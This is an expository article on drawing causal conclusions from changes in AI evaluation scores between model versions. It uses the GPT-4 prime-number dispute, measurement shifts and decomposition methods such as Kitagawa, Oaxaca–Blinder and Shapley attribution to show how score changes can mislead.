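# Causal inference from aggregate evaluation statistics of AI behaviour

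## What an evaluation score describes and what a causal claim adds

Developers and outside evaluators describe an AI system's behaviour with aggregate statistics, single numbers that each summarise many outputs, such as the share of exam questions a model answers correctly or the share of test scenarios in which it misbehaves. When these numbers change between versions of a model, people attribute the change to things like new training data, a stricter safety policy or a different system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's text). Each of these explanations is a causal claim. Causal inference, a field that developed in statistics, epidemiology and economics, studies the conditions under which data can support such claims. A much-discussed 2023 dispute about prime numbers shows how little a change in score can support the explanation given for it.

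### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then the strongest language model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. They asked each version whether a given whole number was prime and told it to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. GPT-4's average reply also shrank from 638 characters to about 4, because the June version skipped the reasoning and answered only yes or no.

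Those figures come from the revised paper. The first draft reported a larger drop, from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* repeated those figures to a wide readership. All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "composite" would score 0%, regardless of whether either could test for primality. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed this out and ran the models on 500 composite numbers. Each was a product of two primes between 1,000 and 20,000 with no factor below 30, so that the last digit would not reveal the answer. The March version called almost all of these prime as well, and the June version called almost all of them composite. In their interpretation, neither version could test for primality, and an update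 had flipped the default guess.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites, drawn uniformly from the same range, to their test. The 84% and 51% are scores on this mixed set. Their breakdown of right and wrong answers lets us calculate each version's score on the primes and on the composites, and the score it would get on numbers picked at random from the range, of which only about 11% are prime.

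| Numbers in the test | March 2023 | June 2023 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 primes (first draft) | 97.6% | 2.4% | −95.2 |
| 500 composites (arithmetic from the revised paper) | 70.4% | 99.8% | +29.4 |
| Both sets together (revised paper) | 84.0% | 51.1% | −32.9 |
| Random whole numbers from 1,000 to 20,000 (arithmetic) | about 73% | about 89% | about +16 |

The models are the same in every row. GPT-4 got much worse, somewhat worse or better, depending on the mix of questions.

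The March version scored 70% on composites but failed almost completely on Narayanan and Kapoor's set, whose composites are harder. About two thirds of the composites in the range end in an even digit or a 5. A rule that answers "composite" for those and "prime" for everything else would score roughly 84% on the mixed test, the same as the March version, though that may be coincidence. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March replies and judged the logic mostly sound, with the right conclusion in seven. Narayanan and Kapoor read replies from the same data and saw that the model listed candidate divisors and then gave a verdict without doing any division. The results on the harder composites seem to be stronger evidence than the eight replies, since a model that really tried the divisors would not have called nearly all of those numbers prime.

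The revised paper has a better argument that GPT-4 really lost something. Without the instruction to think step by step, its accuracy on the mixed set fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%, so most of the drop appears only when the instruction is there. The contrast is sharper on a second task, in which the models had to count the happy numbers in a short interval. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. Accuracy on this task fell from 83.6% to 35.2% with the instruction, but rose slightly without it, from 27.0% to 32.0%. The instruction had therefore about tripled the March version's accuracy, but it raised the June version's by only 3.2 percentage points.

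Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do under some prompt) from its behaviour (what it does under the prompt it is given). All of the evidence above is about behaviour. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) maintained that capability had not degraded and that users needed slightly different prompts to bring it out. For the happy numbers, the published accuracies do not show whether another wording would have restored the reasoning.

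Researchers outside OpenAI could only guess why the update had this result, because they could not observe the training process. Chen and colleagues suspected that the model had become worse at following instructions in general. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds, had included more questions about primes for one version and more about composites for the other.

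### From a difference to an effect

A behaviour metric B assigns a number B(M) to a model M, such as the share of 1,000 numbers that M labels correctly. The change between versions M₁ and M₂ is B(M₂) − B(M₁). In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) call this difference a behavioural shift when it exceeds a threshold suited to the metric and its use. In their invented example, a medical chatbot advises urgent care in 90% of emergencies before a modification and 20% after it, and the threshold is 10 percentage points. Subtracting the scores detects the shift but does not show how the modification caused it. Ciaperoni and colleagues complain that much of the literature on such shifts stops at detection.

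A causal effect is a different kind of subtraction. In the potential-outcomes framework, which statisticians associate with Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin, Y(1) stands for the outcome if a treatment happens and Y(0) for the outcome if it does not, and the effect is Y(1) − Y(0). *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) applies this to models by letting a training stage be the treatment and the finished model's performance the outcome. Any one model either went through the stage or did not, so one of the two terms is always a counterfactual: what would have happened had this one thing been different and the rest the same. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, give a version suited to model development. They write ψ for a training recipe, meaning everything about training that the developer controls, and a for a change to it:

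τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here y(a) is the outcome with the change, y(∅) is the outcome of the unmodified recipe, and E is an average over the randomness the developer does not control.

To see how the two subtractions come apart, split a version into one ingredient a, say the reward signal in training, and everything else, r. The first version is (a₁, r₁) and the second (a₂, r₂). Then

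B(a₂, r₂) − B(a₁, r₁) = [B(a₂, r₂) − B(a₁, r₂)] + [B(a₁, r₂) − B(a₁, r₁)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new reward signal when everything else is also new, and the second is the effect of everything else. An evaluator can usually measure only the left-hand side, because both brackets contain B(a₁, r₂), the score of a model with the old reward and the new everything else, and usually no such model exists. If r₁ and r₂ are the same, the second bracket is zero and the measured change is the effect of the reward. Otherwise, the measured change is consistent with many explanations, including one in which the new reward improved behaviour and something else made it worse.

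If an evaluator runs both versions on the same questions under the same settings, the difference in scores estimates the causal effect of replacing one whole version with the other. That may be all a company needs to decide whether to upgrade, but an engineer trying to reverse a drop in performance needs to know which of the changes between versions to undo.

This problem is harder in medicine, because a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient. A developer can in principle train the missing comparison model, but the main obstacle is cost. König and colleagues note that at the largest scale, developers can afford to train a model only once. Even a retrained model would be an imperfect comparison, because two training runs that differ only in their random seeds can produce models that behave differently.

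### What changes along with the version

An update to a commercial model can change the training data, the rewards, the system prompt, the software that serves the model to users and, on the evaluator's side, the grading. Outsiders can easily vary some of these. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) examines language models as peer reviewers and finds that newer versions accept far fewer of the same papers. To test whether the instructions were responsible, the researchers removed a sentence meant to calibrate the ratings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then accepted 95% of the papers and the later Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. When they instead told the models that about 30% of submissions succeed, the gap was 79 points. When they replaced the long system prompt of Claude Code, the Anthropic tool they used to run the models, with a single line, the older version's acceptance rate fell to 57%. None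 of the newer version's 24 ratings changed, and the gap narrowed to 43 points.

The prompt and the client software affect the size of the gap, but they cannot be its whole cause, because a large gap remains after every change to them. The rest of the cause lies somewhere among the differences between the two models, which an outsider cannot separate from one another.

A system can also change while its name stays the same. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) used daily measurements and found that three chatbots' answers changed for days at a time under the same name. On some days Claude Sonnet 5 reported a knowledge cutoff of August 2026 instead of January, and its judgments differed on exactly those days. Mistral's answers changed at the same time as its chat interface. Claude Opus 5 became much more neutral on five days in the week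 before its successor came out. The timing makes it likely that the provider changed something in each case, but it doesn't show what.

Looking at more versions does not remove the difficulty, because the ingredients of a model tend to change together over time. A confounder is something that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so it can produce an association between them even where the cause has no effect. For AI models, the prominent confounder is release date. Newer model families need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score, but their architecture may not be the reason, because the newer architectures came with newer training data. König and colleagues point out that developers have also come to choose training data that resembles the benchmark tasks. A comparison of old and new architectures supports a causal reading only under what statisticians call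 exchangeability, which means that the models that received the new architecture must not differ systematically from the others in what they would have scored with or without it. Scores and release notes alone cannot test that condition. Testing it requires an experiment or outside knowledge of how developers made their choices.

### Four questions inside one "why"

"Why did the number change?" can mean at least four things:

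1. Did the behaviour change, or only its measurement?
2. Which change in training or deployment produced the new behaviour?
3. Which feature of the input triggers it?
4. Which process inside the model carries it?

Measurement comes first because a change in how a score is measured can make the other three questions pointless. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) returned after two years to a benchmark of 690 simulated office tasks and fixed errors such as answer keys that were wrong by a day and grading that didn't match what the task asked for. The same GPT-4 model scored 49% on the original version and 57% on the repaired one. The best published result rose from 43% to 98% over those two years, so the repairs don't explain most of the progress. However, the tasks have been public since 2024, and Styles and Miller say they cannot separate improvement in the models from exposure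 to the answers in training.

Graders can change too, since many evaluations now use a language model to score outputs and teams replace this judge when a newer one appears. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, froze a pool of research proposals and changed only the judge. Moving from Qwen 3.5 to Qwen 3.6 made the scores more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. Moving from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 was worse, because the new judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, while still writing a specific rationale for each, and 59% of the top-30% selection changed. Anyone tracking a system through such a swap would have recorded a change even though the system was the same.

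It is not always easy to separate a change in behaviour from a problem with the measurement. In the GPT-4 study, the share of programming answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, which display properly on a web page but cause a compiler to reject the code. When Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the share that passed the tests rose from 52% for the earlier version to 70% for the June version. The behaviour did change, and for the worse if a program feeds the output straight into other software, but the original score fell while programming skill, as measured by the tests, improved.

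The second and third questions are the easiest to confuse. The evidence for the claim "GPT-4 got worse at primes because it stopped following the instruction to reason" is a comparison of prompts with and without that instruction. This answers the question about the input, by showing that the phrase that used to trigger reasoning no longer did. Although the claim sounds like an account of what the update did, prompting can't identify which piece of training or deployment removed that response. Identifying it would require two models that differ only in the suspected ingredient.

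A researcher with access to a model's weights (its learned numbers) can look for the parts of its internal computation that produce an answer. Ciaperoni and colleagues warn that examining only the new version does not explain the change, since the old version may have used the same parts. A developer with a full account of which internal parts produce a behaviour would still not know which training data produced those parts.

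### Sampling error and the choice of questions

The first question is whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. If a model gets a share p of n independently drawn questions right, the standard error of that share is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n). For GPT-4 on 1,000 numbers, this gives 1.2 percentage points in March, 1.6 in June, and about 2 for the difference. The observed fall of 33 points is about 17 times as large. A model's randomness also adds noise, because the same question can get a different answer on a second try. Chen and colleagues checked this with an opinion survey. Two runs of the March GPT-3.5 disagreed on 2.8% of the answers and two runs of the June version disagreed on 7.0%, while the March and June versions disagreed on 27%.

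The size of the error in a score depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that are usually both called "accuracy". Benchmark accuracy is the model's probability of answering correctly, averaged over the questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is that probability averaged over the whole population of similar questions from which the test could have been drawn. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, its benchmark accuracy has no sampling error, because a second run would return the same score. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain, because a different set of questions could have given a different score. Running each question many times reduces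 the error in benchmark accuracy towards zero, but beyond a certain point only adding more questions reduces the error in generalized accuracy.

NIST's announcement, *New Report*, states that the usual formula for the standard error, the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy but gives needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark even when the evidence that they differ on the wider population of questions is weak. Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks and recommend a regression model that estimates each question's difficulty and each system's ability. This method gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions.

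A standard error does not account for sampling from the wrong population, though. The June GPT-4's score of 2.4% on 500 primes has a standard error of 0.7 points, so it is a very precise measurement of how the model treats primes, but readers can learn almost nothing from it about how the model treats numbers in general. An average can also change little while individual answers change a lot. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) found gains of under three points between versions that remained after large gains and losses on individual questions mostly cancelled out.

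### Estimand, identification, estimator

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) applies the three usual steps of causal estimation to language models. The researcher first defines the causal estimand, which is the quantity to estimate. The second step, identification, is to state the assumptions under which observable data determine that quantity. The researcher then chooses an estimator, the procedure that computes an estimate from the data.

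*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines a complete estimand as one that names the population, the treatment, the comparator, the outcome and any conditioning variables. Suppose OpenAI had wanted to test the guess that new fine-tuning data flipped GPT-4's default. The population might be whole numbers from 1,000 to 20,000, half of them prime. The treatment is the June fine-tuning data, and the comparator is the March data with everything else as in June. The outcome is the share of numbers that the model calls composite, with the prompt wording held fixed. Researchers who make these choices after seeing the results can switch from one estimand to another, and the table of GPT-4 scores above shows how much latitude that would give them.

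The question Lesci and colleagues study shows what identification involves. They ask how much training on a particular text improves a model's ability to predict that text. We can measure the model's performance on texts it trained on, but not how it would have performed on those same texts had it never seen them. If chance alone decided which texts went into training and which the developer held back, the average over the held-back texts can stand in for the missing quantity, and the estimator is the difference between the two averages. If the developer removed duplicates from the training texts but not from the held-back ones, the two groups are not alike and the same subtraction estimates something else. We can tell which case applies only by knowing how the developer assembled the data.

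König and colleagues group the ways such a study can fail under four headings borrowed from the social sciences. Statistical validity concerns whether the estimate is reliable given a finite, noisy sample. Internal validity concerns whether the estimate reflects a causal effect or the influence of a confounder. External validity concerns whether the result transfers to other settings, for instance from a model small enough for a researcher to retrain to the large one that people use. Construct validity concerns whether the treatment and outcome represent the concepts in the research question, which is doubtful when a test made up entirely of primes is used to measure mathematical skill. Adding more test questions of the same kind improves only statistical validity, so it can make a biased estimate more precise but can't remove the bias.

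## Splitting a change between two versions into parts

When a score changes between two versions, an evaluator can often learn something by splitting the change into parts, without training a new model. The parts might be individual questions, kinds of task, or measured task features such as length. They always add up to the observed change, whether or not they correspond to causes, so an evaluator cannot tell from the arithmetic alone which ones do.

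### Gains and losses on individual questions

If each version answers every question once, the change in accuracy equals the share of questions that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong. A three-point gain could come from 3% of answers improving and none getting worse, or from 20% improving and 17% getting worse. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call a change from right to wrong a negative flip. They studied five updates of small open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), each of which raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125 problems, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved.

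On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, the answers lost in an update were largely the ones the old model was unsure of. If we pick one question that flipped from right to wrong and one that stayed right, the old model had been less confident about the flipped one 74% to 84% of the time, depending on the update. On HumanEval the figure was only 44% to 64%, where 50% is chance.

The number of lost answers also depends on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studies language models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search query. Moving from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to version 3.5 produced regressions on 4.8% of the judgments with one prompt and 11.5% with another. Where the newer model was a real improvement, going back to the old version could lose considerably more correct judgments than upgrading had.

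### Telling a changed answer from a noisy one

A single answer per version mixes real changes with the model's own randomness. Sheng and Lu avoid this by making each model always choose its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), but then a tiny change in the probabilities can flip an answer. Cacioli instead asked each version every question ten times. To decide which differences were real, he used the reliable change index, a statistic from clinical psychology that tests whether a patient's score moved by more than the questionnaire's own error. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the ten answers that the old and the new version got right, then

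RCI = (p₂ − p₁) / √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²)

SEM is each version's standard error of measurement. Cacioli estimated it by splitting the ten answers into random halves and checking how well the halves agreed. An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration. With his estimates, a question had to gain or lose at least two correct answers out of ten to cross either threshold.

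Cacioli applied this to two updates of small models, using 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics. Accuracy rose from 37.0% with Meta's Llama 3 to 38.6% with Llama 3.1, and from 44.9% with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to 47.7% with Qwen 3.

| Update and questions counted | Reliably improved | No reliable change | Reliably deteriorated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1, all 2,000 | 11.0% | 78.7% | 10.3% |
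| Llama 3 to 3.1, 952 analysable | 33.7% | 37.9% | 28.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3, all 2,000 | 15.3% | 72.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3, 652 analysable | 46.9% | 14.1% | 39.0% |

The analysable sets exclude questions that both versions always got wrong (floor items) or always got right (ceiling items). These excluded questions make up 52% of the benchmark for Llama and 67% for Qwen. Excluding questions because they did not change necessarily raises the share that did. For Qwen, 86% of the analysable questions changed in one direction or the other, but these are 28% of the whole benchmark, which is the figure that matters to someone using the model on similar questions.

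The two Llama rows can't both be right. Leaving out unchanged questions should not alter the number that changed, yet the percentages imply 426 changed questions in the first row and 591 in the second. Several of the paper's other Llama figures fit the lower count. The Qwen rows agree with each other.

Cacioli also compared the counts with chance by shuffling the version labels 1,000 times. For Qwen, the 306 improvements exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled counts, which was 299, but the 254 deteriorations did not. The shuffling seems to test whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other. If a coin toss decided the direction of each of Qwen's 560 reliable changes, there would be 280 improvements on average and about 299 at the 95th percentile, which matches the reported threshold. Gains and losses cannot both pass a test of that kind, so the result doesn't show that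 the deteriorations were noise. The reported threshold for Llama, 229, fits the same calculation with 426 changes, and neither its 220 improvements nor its 206 deteriorations exceed it.

The size of the changes is better evidence that they were real. Among the Qwen questions that changed reliably, the median change was nine answers out of ten, which random sampling almost never produces. Smaller changes are less certain because the index uses one error estimate for all questions. A version always answers many of them the same way, which makes the estimate too small for questions of middling difficulty. If both versions have a 50% chance of getting a question right, their scores out of ten will differ by two or more about half the time, and the index would count each such difference as reliable. Cacioli reports that separate error estimates for each level of difficulty yielded even more reliable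 changes in total, but these could still include false alarms in the middle range. Comparing a single answer from each version is less accurate than using the index. For Llama, it flagged 329 questions as changed, of which the index classified 83 as unchanged, and it missed 179 of the 425 that the index classified as changed.

Questions that the old version almost always failed tended to improve, and those it almost always got right tended to deteriorate. Of the 454 analysable questions on which Llama 3 scored at most 20%, 163 improved and none deteriorated. Of the 187 on which it scored at least 80%, none improved and 105 deteriorated. Cacioli calls this regression toward the middle, since a score at either extreme can only move inward. His exclusion rule adds to the pattern, because a question that the old version always failed stays in the analysis only if the new version sometimes gets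 it right. Anyone who tests an update on a list of the old version's failures will probably see improvement on that list even if the new version is no better overall.

Llama 3.1 had a net loss of questions in physics and Qwen 3 had one in law, while each had a net gain in the other three subjects. Cacioli argues that regression toward the middle would affect all subjects alike, so the training must have favoured some subjects over others. That's plausible, but a subject in which the old version scored high has more questions that can only fall, and the starting scores may differ between families. The link between subject and direction of change is also weak, with a Cramér's V (a measure of association from 0 to 1) of 0.12 for Llama and 0.15 for Qwen.

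### Shares and rates

A list of changed questions is hard to interpret, so analysts usually sort the outputs into groups. They might group them by subject, by language, by type of task, or by the personality setting that a user has chosen, as in OpenAI's breakdown of its models' mentions of goblins. An overall rate then depends on the rate within each group and on each group's share of the total. If group g makes up a share w of the tasks and the model misbehaves in a fraction r of them, the overall rate is

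B = Σ w r

where the sum runs over the groups. Write w′ and r′ for the same quantities under the new version. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way of splitting the difference between two such rates in 1955:

B′ − B = Σ (w′ − w)(r + r′)/2 + Σ (r′ − r)(w + w′)/2

Multiplying out the brackets confirms the formula. The mixed products w′r and wr′ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, leaving w′r′ − wr for each group. The first sum is the composition effect, in which the shares change while each group's rate stays at the average of its old and new values. The second is the rate effect, in which the rates change while the shares stay at their averages.

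A hypothetical company monitors its deployed model for misconduct. Under version A, 80% of tasks are chats and 20% are agentic tasks, in which the model works through many steps with software tools. Misconduct occurs in 2% of the chats and 10% of the agentic tasks. Under version B, half the tasks are chats and half are agentic, and the misconduct rates are 1% and 8%, respectively.

| Tasks | Share, A to B | Misconduct, A to B | Composition effect (points) | Rate effect (points) |
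|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80% to 50% | 2% to 1% | −0.45 | −0.65 |
| Agentic | 20% to 50% | 10% to 8% | +2.70 | −0.70 |
| All | | 3.6% to 4.5% | +2.25 | −1.35 |

Misconduct rose by 0.9 percentage points. The shift towards agentic tasks added 2.25 points, and lower misconduct rates within groups subtracted 1.35. Only the total of the composition column is very informative, because one group's share can't grow unless another's shrinks.

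### Simpson's paradox

Version B has a lower misconduct rate than version A on both chats and agentic tasks, but a higher rate overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It can occur when the two types of task have different misconduct rates and the versions' overall rates weight them differently.

The standard real example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted 30.35% of the women who applied, 14.17 percentage points fewer than of the men, but the gap did not appear in the same way within departments, because women tended to apply to more crowded ones. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) uses these data to demonstrate a general method for attributing changes in a statistic. The method splits the gap into +14.51 points from the numbers of applicants and −28.68 points from the numbers admitted. These parts also add up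 exactly, but neither measures how departments treated women or which departments women chose. An exact sum therefore doesn't show that the analyst chose useful parts.

A full reversal can occur only if the groups' shares differ between the two versions. If an evaluator gives both versions the same test, the shares are equal, the composition effect is zero, and a version that does worse in every group must do worse overall. Gains in some groups can still offset losses in others, so the average may not show the losses. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) compares models before and after training that targets bias about one attribute. The aggregate results showed no harm to the other attributes, but the breakdown showed significantly worse behaviour in ambiguous situations involving physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper presents this as Simpson's paradox, but when the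 questions are the same before and after training, it is better described as cancellation, as with Cacioli's gains and losses.

Even on a fixed test, the designers chose what share of the questions would come from each subdomain. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) measures how evenly language models perform across the subdomains of 19 benchmarks. Where performance was uneven, removing questions from overrepresented subdomains changed the aggregate scores substantially. The GPT-4 test on prime numbers was an extreme case of such overrepresentation.

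### From groups to regression

Groups become unwieldy when many features of a task matter at once. If an analyst sorts tasks by length, language, number of tools and type of customer, most of the groups will be nearly empty. The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which two economists developed separately in 1973 and which researchers have used widely on wage gaps, replaces the groups with a regression. The analyst fits a line for each version that predicts the outcome from a feature x of the task, with intercept α and slope β for the old version and α′ and β′ for the new one. If x̄ and x̄′ are the average values of the feature, the change in the average outcome is

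(x̄′ − x̄)β + [(α′ − α) + x̄′(β′ − β)]

Economists call the first term the explained component because differences in the measured features account for it. They call the bracket the unexplained component. With several features, the first term becomes a sum with one entry for each feature.

To put the misconduct example in this form, we set x to 1 for an agentic task and 0 for a chat. Version A's misconduct rate in percent is 2 + 8x and version B's is 1 + 7x, and the average of x rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The explained component is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 points. The unexplained component is −1 + 0.5 × (7 − 8) = −1.5 points.

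This differs from the earlier +2.25 and −1.35 because the formula weights the change in tasks by version A's rates, whereas Kitagawa's method uses the average of both versions' rates. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which applies both methods to changes in jobs' exposure to AI, notes that the explained component closely corresponds to Kitagawa's composition effect if the regression has a separate indicator for every group. With fewer indicators, or a straight line through a continuous feature, the rates for missing combinations depend on the regression's assumptions, so it will give a rate for very long tasks in a rare language even if the old version never received such a task.

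The term "explained" can mislead, because it means only that differences in measured features account for part of the gap arithmetically. The unexplained component contains everything else, including any real change in the model and any relevant task feature that nobody measured.

### Swapping one mechanism at a time

Neither method specifies how the features are related. In *Why did the distribution change?*, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues at Amazon (2021) start from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. Each variable has a mechanism, which is its probability distribution given its direct causes. In the misconduct example, the graph might run from the type of customer to the type of task to misconduct. The mechanisms are then the mix of customers, the mix of tasks each type of customer sends, and the frequency of misconduct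 on each type of task.

The method begins with all the old mechanisms and replaces them with the new ones, one at a time. After each replacement, the analyst recalculates the outcome and credits the change to the mechanism just replaced. The credit depends on which mechanisms the analyst has already replaced. To remove this dependence, Budhathoki and colleagues average each mechanism's credit over all possible orders, which gives the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Three mechanisms have six possible orders and ten have over three million, so large problems need approximations.

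The researchers tried the method on 30,718 US census records from 1994, to find out why more men than women earned over $50,000 a year. Their graph has arrows from education to occupation and from both to income. The method attributed nearly the whole gap to the mechanism for occupation given education, and almost none to education itself or to pay within occupations. This result depends on the graph. The researchers used an algorithm to suggest which variables were connected, but chose the directions of the arrows from their own knowledge. The graph also has only three variables, so the share attributed to the occupation mechanism includes the effects of differences in field of study and family responsibilities, which the paper mentions as possible reasons.

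*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method to explain changes in a model's performance. A hospital might find that a model it has not altered predicts less accurately for this year's patients than for last year's. The adapted method attributes the drop to changes in particular mechanisms that generate the data. It estimates performance under each combination of old and new mechanisms by giving more weight to the old cases that would be more common under that combination.

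They use a small example to prove that a causal graph is needed. A model predicts Y as φX, where φ is a constant, and its performance is measured by squared error. In one case, Y causes X and the average of Y moves from μ₁ to μ₂. In the other, X causes Y and the average of X moves from μ₁ to μ₂. The error changes by (1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²) in both cases, so you can't tell from the performance figures whether a change in Y or in X was responsible. Data without interventions is often not enough to determine the direction of an arrow in the graph.

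Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, use a method that does not require the full causal graph. They first split a performance gap into broad parts, such as the part due to a different mix of patients and the part due to different outcomes for similar patients. This resembles the Oaxaca–Blinder split but does not assume linear relationships. They then score each variable by how well a hypothetical change in that variable alone would explain how the gap varies across patients. They acknowledge that without more causal knowledge, one can only guess what such a change would look like. The variable scores are therefore more useful for choosing what to investigate than for assigning responsibility.

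### When the model is what changed

Zhang and colleagues assume one fixed model and changing data. A comparison between versions has a changing model, and sometimes changing data as well. Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing address this case in *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) by treating the model as one more thing to swap. Let f₁ and f₂ be the old and new models and x₁ and x₂ the old and new inputs. The model's share of the change in output is

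½[f₂(x₁) − f₁(x₁)] + ½[f₂(x₂) − f₁(x₂)]

and the inputs get the rest. Applied to groups of tasks, with the shares as inputs and the rates as the model, this is Kitagawa's formula. Two of the four terms are counterfactual, namely the new model on the old inputs and the old model on the new inputs. In the misconduct example they come to 2.4% for version B on version A's tasks and 6.0% for version A on version B's tasks.

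Economists developed decompositions for settings such as wage gaps, where they have to estimate such terms because nobody can pay the same women under the rules that apply to men and observe the result. A developer who has kept both models and a log of the tasks can often measure the terms directly by running each model on the other's tasks.

This method requires version A, which may no longer be available. In a long conversation or an agentic task, what the model receives next depends on what it has just done, so a recorded task fixes only the starting point. The evaluator must simulate the user or the software environment from there, and the measured counterfactual is only as accurate as the simulation. Even with perfect measurements, the method cannot divide the −1.35 points among the differences between A and B, because it treats the model as a single item.

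### How the parts depend on the analyst's choices

In the invented example, the size of each part depends on which change we make first. If we change the tasks first, the rate goes from 3.6% to 6.0% and then to 4.5%, so the tasks add 2.4 points and the model subtracts 1.5. If we change the model first, the rate goes from 3.6% to 2.4% and then to 4.5%, so the model subtracts 1.2 points and the tasks add 2.1. Instead of averaging the two orders, some analysts report a third part, the interaction. They would list +2.4 points for the tasks, −1.2 for the model and −0.3 for the interaction, which arises because the rate fell most in the group that grew.

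These differences are small, but the order sometimes changes a component's sign. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) compared deaths among men and women in intensive care, using 139 subsets of one set of patient records. They calculated each Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition twice, once with each sex as the reference group. At least one component changed sign in 27 of the 139 subsets with linear regression, and in 76 with TabPFN, a more flexible model that uses a neural network pretrained for tables of data. Many of these reversals could be noise, since only 2 of the 27 with linear regression and 19 of the 76 with TabPFN were statistically significant at the 5% level.

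As a similar example, suppose our invented company's version B misbehaved in 3% of chats and only 1% of agentic tasks. At version A's rates, the shift towards agentic tasks adds 2.4 percentage points to the misconduct rate. At version B's rates, it removes 0.6 points, because agentic tasks have become safer than chats. The Shapley average is +0.9, which describes neither model correctly. Quintero and colleagues object to averaging for this reason and recommend reporting both directions. Here the two directions are also useful for different practical questions, the first for a company still using version A and the second for one that has already moved to version B.

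The choice of groups can matter even more than the order. With the original rates, suppose the agentic tasks were of two kinds, short and long. Under version A, half were short, with 4% misconduct, and half were long, with 16%, which gives the 10% in the table. Under version B, three quarters were short, with 5%, and one quarter were long, with 17%, which gives 8%. Version B is then worse on both kinds, so its apparent improvement on agentic tasks is another case of Simpson's paradox.

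| Grouping | Composition effect (points) | Rate effect (points) | Total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, agentic | +2.25 | −1.35 | +0.90 |
| Chat, short agentic, long agentic | +1.20 | −0.30 | +0.90 |

Both rows are correct arithmetic on the same logs. A reader could not tell from the first row that a finer division would move more than a point from one column to the other, and a still finer division could do so again. With very fine groups, however, each group's rate is based on a handful of tasks and is mostly noise.

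### Parts that are wrong even when nothing about the model changed

At a minimum, a decomposition should attribute none of the change to the model if the model is the same in both periods. Kitagawa's formula meets this requirement if the tasks within each group are comparable, because every term of the rate effect contains r′ − r, which is then zero. Some more sophisticated methods fail to meet it. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) tests two popular tools for extending the Oaxaca–Blinder approach to nonlinear models, functional ANOVA and accumulated local effects. Both tools break a complicated prediction function into a sum of simpler pieces, such as one for each feature.

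In their example for functional ANOVA, the outcome is x₁ + x₂ in both populations, so the relationship between features and outcome is identical. Both features average zero in the first population, but x₁ averages μ in the second. Functional ANOVA makes each feature's piece average zero within each population and puts the remainder into a constant. The piece for x₁ is therefore x₁ in the first population and x₁ − μ in the second. An analyst who compares the pieces finds a difference of −μ and wrongly concludes that the outcome now responds differently to x₁. The constant changes by +μ, which cancels this difference, so the total for "changed relationship" is correctly zero even though the breakdown by feature is wrong.

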